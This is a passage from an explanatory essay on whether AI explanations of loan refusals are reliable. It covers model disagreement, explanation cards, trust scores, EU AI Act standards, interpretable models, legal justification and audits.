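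In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The disagreement often affected the reasons an applicant would hear. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8% they had none of the three in common.

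Thackshanaramana B examined 200 people in a census dataset whose incomes two models had classified identically. The tree-based model's top features were consistently marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor looking only at the top three reasons might suspect sex discrimination in the logistic regression model but not in the tree-based one, although both had made the same decisions about these people.

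However, the models were only roughly equivalent. Average accuracy was 79.2% for logistic regression and about 82% for the others, and all five agreed on only 68.3% of cases. Whatever made them disagree on the other cases may also account for some of the difference between their explanations. A smaller experiment included neural networks, and two networks of the same kind disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the study does not show whether it would make their explanations more similar.

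A small example suggests that robustness would help only in part. Suppose every past applicant had as many income points as savings points. One lender's model uses only income, another's uses only savings, and each approves people with at least 2 points on the measure it uses. The models make the same decision for everyone in the data. If an applicant has 1 point of each, the first lender would tell her that her income was too low, and the second would tell her that her savings were too low. The models are equally robust because she is 1 point from approval in both.

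A third model could average the two inputs. If distance means the largest change to any single input, this model is no more robust than the others, because she would still need one more point of each. In straight-line distance, she would be about 1.41 from approval, so training for robustness by this measure would favour the average. Robust training can therefore narrow the choice between models, but the result depends on which measure of distance the developer picks.

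None of this makes an explanation illegal. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure the lender actually applied, and each explanation can be faithful to its own model. But if several models are equally good, the lender can choose the one whose explanations are easiest to defend. No court has yet decided whether the duty to explain limits that choice.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

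Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the usefulness of an explanation depends on the interests of the people involved. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. A bank that refuses a loan has little reason to reveal a weakness, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Most legal duties to explain apply in situations like the bank's.

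The bank can often choose among several defensible explanations without lying. For example, integrated gradients and SHAP give different explanations for Anna's refusal. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary for general readers, add that the training data and the shape of the model's decision boundary also affect the explanation. Developers control these choices, and they can also design explanations to conceal what a model relies on.

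An outside examiner may not be able to catch this. According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, and several conflicting explanations may pass that check. An examiner with enough access to the model to test more thoroughly could often test the decisions directly and would no longer need the explanation. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft of the AI Act, but their objection still applies because the final version added a right to an explanation without saying which method to use.

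Robust training might leave a lender with fewer explanations to choose from. If a model is a weighted sum, integrated gradients and SHAP agree when they use the same baseline, because both multiply each feature's weight by the feature's difference from the baseline. Some robust image networks seem to become more linear, which would make the methods disagree less. But the lender would still choose the baseline, and changing the baseline was enough to change the main reason for refusal in the American example.

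Lenders and applicants share some interests. A bank that refuses someone who would have repaid loses a good customer, so it benefits if she can show that it made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, base their account on this shared interest. They hold decision makers to their own aims, such as lending to people who will repay. But they acknowledge that many real disputes are more adversarial. A bank may prefer losing a few good customers to paying for a review of every refusal.

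### Knowing the reason and proving a mistake

An applicant who understands why she was refused a loan can try to meet the lender's conditions or argue that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that common explanations give her little help in challenging the decision. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems backwards, and if it is, the model makes an error somewhere near her application. But the error might affect only people who ask for slightly more, and her own refusal might be correct.

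The same problem arises if a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. The refusal may be wrong, but the approval may be wrong instead, or both decisions may be right. For example, a lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

A more robust model would make this kind of evidence rarer, because the nearest applicant with a different result would be further away, but its refusals could still be wrong. For example, if a model refuses everyone, no counterfactual exists for any of its decisions, yet it wrongly refuses every applicant who would have repaid.

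Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The lender may have used wrong data about the applicant. It may have ignored something important, just as a school might ignore earlier drafts that prove a student accused of cheating wrote her essay herself. Or other models, developed the same way and equally supported by the data, may give different predictions for the applicant.

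They express the last of these as a probability. Suppose 70% of the equally good models would refuse an applicant and 30% would approve her. If her data justify approval, 70% of the models are wrong, and if they justify refusal, 30% are. A lender that picked a model at random would therefore have at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the chosen model would not reveal any of this.

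They interpret the GDPR as already giving people a right to such evidence, as part of the right to contest a decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice has linked explanations to the ability to challenge a decision but has not ruled that a lender must disclose what other models would have decided.

Huang and Grote apply a lower standard and ask whether an explanation gives someone enough evidence to demand a review. A counterfactual can provide that evidence if it changes only a feature that the decision maker is not allowed to use. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that he would have got an interview if he had been white.

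But a company has no obvious reason to offer him that counterfactual. Counterfactuals for applicants normally cover only things they can change, such as their work experience, so an explanation that helps him apply again may leave out what he would need to challenge the first decision. A model might also favour white men without favouring white people or men in general, so a full check has to cover every combination of such features. The number of combinations grows quickly, from three with two features to 1,023 with ten.

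Sometimes the applicant also needs specialist knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is correct that his diet raised the predicted risk. This pattern is reasonable for most people because a vegan diet can lead to iron deficiency, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron in the body. He could use the explanation to argue that the pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knows enough about iron and his own illness.

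Where Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies, a person can ask for human intervention without first proving a mistake. The explanation then matters mainly during the review. A reviewer who sees only that the model is robust and that its reasons look sensible may simply confirm the refusal.

### Finding errors in the data

Imperfect explanations can still help people correct their records. Suppose Anna has 2 income points, but the lender recorded only 1 because it missed her second job. Integrated gradients and SHAP give her income different weights, but neither weight is zero. If the letter also states the recorded value, she can see the mistake and send the lender her payslips.

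An explanation can help someone find an error in their record only if it includes the relevant entry. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio she would have needed, she can calculate that she already meets the condition and conclude that the record is wrong. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may never notice the error. Showing her the whole record would be more reliable, and the GDPR already entitles her to a copy of her data. An explanation can then help her decide which errors are worth disputing.

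Prediction robustness offers a different kind of protection against bad data. Anna was at a distance of 1 from approval, so she would have been refused even if her recorded income had been wrong by half a point. If a model is more robust at the applications it receives, fewer of its decisions will depend on small errors, whether or not anyone explains those decisions. But some errors are large. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to someone else with the same name. If a lender attributes a stranger's unpaid debts to an applicant, even a robust model may refuse her, and she needs to know that those debts were part of the decision.

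## What could regulators require to make explanations reliable?

Robust training does not guarantee faithful explanations, so regulators who want reliable explanations would have to require them more directly. They could make lenders test their explanations, use models that people can read, or justify decisions in legal terms. In some settings, they could instead drop explanations to applicants and rely on audits and human review. None of these proposals depends on robust models producing better explanations, but robustness would make some of them work better.

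| Requirement | What a lender would do when it refuses a loan | What a robust model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Tested explanations | State where its explanation holds | Advice that survives larger changes |
| Technical standards | Run the tests in the standard | Nothing, unless the standard accepts robustness in place of those tests |
| Inherently interpretable models | Show how the applicant's points add up | Fewer decisions that depend on small errors |
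| Legal justification | Argue from the facts and the rules | Nothing |
| Audits and human review | Let outsiders test the model and a person recheck the decision | Fewer decisions that depend on small errors |

### Stating where an explanation holds

Suppose a bank refuses a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She may plan to save the difference over two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that $15,000 would also be enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that neither assumption follows from a counterfactual explanation like this one. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the incomes of people in California. For one person, working more hours than the counterfactual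 suggested reversed the favourable prediction.

One proposal is for providers to add an explanation card, which states in plain language what a person can and cannot conclude. An example card for a loan comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The applicant learns that the lender refused her because she has no savings, and that she should open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. This advice holds as long as her savings stay above 100 marks and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans do not affect it, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, similar applicants under the age of 26.5 get the same refusal and the same advice.

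An applicant who opened a checking account could lose the loan, but a lender that only wanted a plausible letter would leave out the condition about the account because it sounds absurd. The card does not list age as a harmless feature, so a 26-year-old can't tell whether the advice will hold after her next birthday.

A lender can read these limits off a decision tree, because each final branch covers a box of inputs that all get the same decision. Suppose a tree approves people with at least 2 income points and 1 savings point, and approves anyone else only if they have at least 5 savings points. The lender refuses an applicant with 1 income point and 3 savings points, and tells her that 2.5 income points would be enough. That would put her in the box for the first rule, so she would still get the loan if her income reached only 2 or if she spent 2 of her savings points. To find out who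 else the advice fits, the lender lowers the box's income limit by the suggested increase of 1.5 points and keeps the part where the tree refuses people. The advice fits everyone with at least 0.5 but less than 2 income points, and at least 1 but less than 5 savings points.

Raising her income to exactly 2 points would have been the smallest sufficient change, but it would have left no margin, since the tree would refuse her again at 1.99. Advice that still works after small setbacks therefore has to ask for more than the minimum. The model's prediction robustness at the suggested input is how far that input can change before the prediction does. A more robust model might allow advice that still works after larger changes, although the applicant might also have to change more to be approved.

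Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual needs such a box to be informative, meaning that it narrows down how the model could behave for other people. They measure this by how well the remaining possible models could fit random labels. Without a box, a counterfactual fixes the decision at only one point, and a continuous function can pass through that point and still give any decisions to a finite number of other applicants. A box is informative because other applicants can fall inside it. Even a tiny box counts as informative, so the card has to state the box's size.

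For a decision tree, the boxes are exact. A deep network has no final branches to read, so the lender would need a robustness checker to prove that a box contains no refusals. This is feasible for small networks but hard for large ones. The guarantee also assumes that the lender keeps the same model, so the advice may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model while the applicant is saving.

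### A card for SHAP scores

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for a doctor who uses SHAP to check a model's predictions of heart disease. Suppose age has a SHAP score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient if he were ten years older. This can be wrong, because the scores of his other features may also change with age. In one of the researchers' examples, older patients had higher SHAP scores for age, but raising one patient's age lowered his predicted risk.

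The card plots the scores for age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The provider then varies each neighbour's age in the model's input, keeps everything else fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of the resulting curves. If the lines are close together, the plot shows roughly how age affects the prediction in this group, but the doctor should not read it that way if they are far apart.

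In a credit case, one more income point would raise Anna's score by 1, but it would not change the score of someone with 3 income points and 1 savings point. In a group that included both, the lines would be far apart, and the lender could not use the SHAP scores for income to advise anyone. In a group where everyone's savings exceeded their income by at least a point, an extra income point would raise each person's score by exactly 1.

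The card therefore works only if the model is nearly additive within the group, meaning that each feature has its own effect regardless of the others. Günther and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can be from additive. Suppose that, among people with the same value of a feature, that feature's SHAP score has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$, and that this is true for all $d$ features. Then some additive model $g$ satisfies

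$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le d^2 \varepsilon$$

where the average is over the group. This limit is loose when there are many features. With 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is 0.4, which says almost nothing about a score between 0 and 1. The provider can instead fit an additive model and measure the error directly, as Günther and colleagues also suggest. The dotted lines have a limit of their own, because they cover only the 50 neighbours and not everyone who resembles the patient.

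Robust training might help, because some robust image networks seem to become more linear, and a linear model is additive. Nobody has shown that this happens with loan data, so a regulator should ask for the card rather than assume that a robust model would have a good one.

Lenders would write their own cards, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues described in 2022 would remain. Bordt also co-wrote the card proposal. A card does give an examiner more to check than an ordinary explanation. If the lender states that everyone in a box will get the loan, the examiner can run the model on inputs from that box, and a single refusal proves the card wrong. This extra information would also help anyone who wanted to copy the model. It is unclear how well applicants would understand the cards. Günther and colleagues cite a study of lay users to support giving counterfactuals as ranges,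 but leave user tests of the cards to future work.

### Why a single trust score can mislead

Ralinirina and colleagues, whose audit of SHAP and LIME gave a puzzling flat result, want to combine stability and faithfulness into one "Trust Score", with the certification of explanations as a long-term aim. Stability is 1 if small changes to the input leave the explanation unchanged. To measure faithfulness, they replace the highest-ranked features with their average values and compute

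$$F = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\text{replaced}})|}{|f(x)|}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The Trust Score is the average of the two.

The formula gives higher scores to explanations that name irrelevant features. Suppose the average applicant has 2 income points. An explanation that correctly names income as the main reason Anna was refused gets a faithfulness score of 0, because replacing her income with the average raises her score from 1 to 2. Suppose the form also records her debts, which the model doesn't use. An explanation that names her debts as the main reason gets a faithfulness score of 1, because replacing them changes nothing. If both explanations are perfectly stable, the correct one gets a Trust Score of 0.5 and the false one gets 1.

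Reversing the formula would put the correct explanation first, but the false one would still get 0.5 for being stable. A regulator should therefore require separate results for correctness and stability, because a stable explanation doesn't help an applicant if it is wrong.

### Technical standards

Regulators rarely write detailed tests into laws. The AI Act leaves the details to harmonised standards and presumes that a high-risk system that conforms to them meets the requirements they cover. Developing these standards has been slow, according to a European Parliament timeline from October 2026 that draws partly on European Commission data. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.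 By October 2026 the two bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the main draft standards. Judging by their titles, none is specifically about the quality of explanations. They cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity, bias, logging, transparency and human oversight. A test of explanations would fit best in the transparency draft, which CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as a set of concepts, requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

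The draft on human oversight comes closest to the subject. In the edition from Germany's standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the table of contents lists sections on tools for interpreting outputs and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It lists none on testing whether an interpretation is faithful. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. The standards bodies have treated robustness separately, and in 2025 DIN listed a project for a part on accuracy and robustness.

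An international specification on explainability already exists, but it would be a poor model for European law. ISO/IEC (2025) allows an explanation to give either a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which gives information that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not it played any part. If high debts are sufficient grounds to refuse a loan, the letter that gives Anna's debts as the reason could count as a justification, even though the model never used them. ISO/IEC also allows explanations for end users to favour "comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". The Court of Justice, by contrast, requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

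A European standard could start with checks that are already reliable. A lender can run its model on every counterfactual before sending it, to confirm that the person would get the loan. It can also identify the features its model ignores and check that no letter gives one as a reason. Removal scores are less suitable as a pass mark, because they can't be compared fairly across models and a lender could choose the version that makes its own model look best. Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness, but the first two checks don't depend on the outcome, so standards bodies could adopt them now and add others later.

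### Requiring models that people can read

Rudin would avoid most of these tests by requiring inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The strict version of her proposal would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. A lender with an interpretable model could show an applicant the points she received for each factor, her total and the threshold for approval.

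Interpretable models seem to lose little accuracy on data in tables. In Thackshanaramana B's comparison, logistic regression was on average nearly three percentage points less accurate than models that combined many trees. The same difference in lending would mean about 280 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications. That is enough to matter, but another kind of interpretable model might do better than logistic regression. Rudin's three rules predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did, and the risk scores of Moshkovitz and colleagues were about as accurate as the alternatives.

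Many banks may already use interpretable models. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, mainly to understand and improve the models rather than to explain decisions to customers. Górski adds that even a simple formula takes some skill to follow. Applicants can understand points that add up to a total more easily than the coefficients of a logistic regression, so a rule that only required an "interpretable" model could still leave them with little understanding of a decision.

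Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks her remedy is out of date. A decision tree cannot replace a language model that reads documents and writes text, and organisations increasingly build such models into their decisions. Leonelli suggests keeping the language model but using a Bayesian network for the reasoning. This is a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they depend on one another. For a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as employment status, income and residence from the documents. The network would check whether these facts are consistent, send doubtful ones back, and calculate the result. Someone who disagreed could challenge a particular fact or link in the diagram.

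This is a conceptual design, and Leonelli regards translating text into variables as its most uncertain part. The objection is also weaker in lending, where income, debts and payment history are already numbers. A lender could use a language model to read payslips and a points table to make the decision. If the model misread a payslip, the applicant could notice the error if the lender's letter listed the recorded figures.

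Regulators could require interpretable models, such as short decision trees, even if robustness and explainability aren't linked. This wouldn't make decisions robust, because many loan applicants could still fall so close to a tree's threshold that a small change in their data would flip the decision. But anyone who can read the tree can see that threshold and ask the lender to defend it.

### Justifying the decision

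Even a faithful explanation may give an applicant no grounds to contest a decision. Suppose a lender tells a 55-year-old that his age contributed 40% to the decision to refuse him a loan. He knows what the model did, but not why his age should count against him. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judgment to state the facts and the rules and to show how the outcome follows from them, not to describe the judge's brain activity or passing moods. A Polish judge who relies on an expert's opinion cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks that a bank should not be able to simply cite a credit score either. For Anna, a justification might set out her income, the monthly repayments, the bank's limit on repayments as a share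 of income, and why the loan would exceed it.

Górski's own research supports the complaint about technical explanations. When he and a colleague showed lawyers passages in which LIME, SHAP or a heat map marked the most important words, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Explanations of tax decisions were also unlike anything tax lawyers normally work with.

Some supervisors also seem to want more than a technical account. Górski cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, organisations should state what kinds of data they use, why those data are relevant, and how they build a person's profile and use it in the decision. He also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification of automated decisions. He cites a 2020 paper in which Germany's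 central bank says that technical explanation methods give only a limited view of how a model reaches its conclusions.

The danger is that the justification will be invented. A lender could use a deep network to refuse applicants and then look for a respectable reason in each one's file. Something similar happened with COMPAS in the United States. Górski notes that courts accepted that the tool's workings could stay secret because the decision had a separate rationale. He suggests that language models could one day write justifications, but recognises that they sometimes produce false statements, and is working on logical rules to constrain them.

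Górski wants the justification as well as an account of what the system did, which removes part of the danger. Regulators could also test whether lenders apply the reasons they give. If a bank tells Anna that repayments may not exceed 40% of income, an auditor can look for similar applicants above 40% who got the loan. If there are many, either the rule is not the real reason or the bank applies it unequally. This test works for any model, robust or not, because it uses only decisions and stated reasons.

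### Dropping explanations to end users

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that a right to explanation may sometimes do applicants more harm than good. They ask why the law makes decision makers give reasons at all, and find four purposes:

- to improve the decision, because people think more carefully when they must defend their choices
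- to let the person affected challenge it
- to respect the people involved as capable of giving and understanding reasons
- to strengthen the decision maker's authority.

An automated explanation does little to make decisions more careful, because a model produces the same output whether or not someone will later read a SHAP plot. It also does little to help applicants challenge a decision if they can't understand the plot or the lender has shaped it to discourage challenges. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that a machine's output can convey the respect for an applicant that a person's reasons would.

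The fourth purpose worries them because automated explanations serve it too well. They cite an experiment in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of hundreds of papers on explanations, which found that research on using explanations to persuade users or increase their trust had grown sharply over the previous decades, while research on making systems transparent had levelled off or declined. The students' trust in robust networks' saliency maps is a more recent example of the same danger.

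On the first purpose, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that explanations may influence the people who build and choose the model, but expect the effect to be small. In credit it could be considerable. A lender that has to tell customers it cut their limits because of where they shop may decide not to use that information. This only works if the explanation is faithful, because a lender that can give a more comfortable reason has no need to change its model.

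Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no alternative, so a regulator who accepted their argument would need other safeguards, such as audits. An auditor with access to the model can change an applicant's sex or age and see whether the decision changes, or compare error rates between groups, without relying on the lender's explanations. If lenders logged their inputs, an auditor could also rerun disputed decisions. A draft standard on logging, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026.

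Human review is another safeguard, but a reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a decision may just confirm it. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families and officials accepted the results because a computer had produced them. Reviewers therefore need an explanation even if applicants do not get one. The argument against giving explanations to end users does not apply to reviewers, who can have the training and time to check them that applicants usually lack.

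The argument for dropping explanations is most convincing when the person affected couldn't use one and an auditor can test the system thoroughly. It is less convincing for lending, because applicants know things that auditors don't. An audit could show that a lender's model is accurate and treats men and women alike, but it would probably not reveal that the lender had missed Anna's second job.
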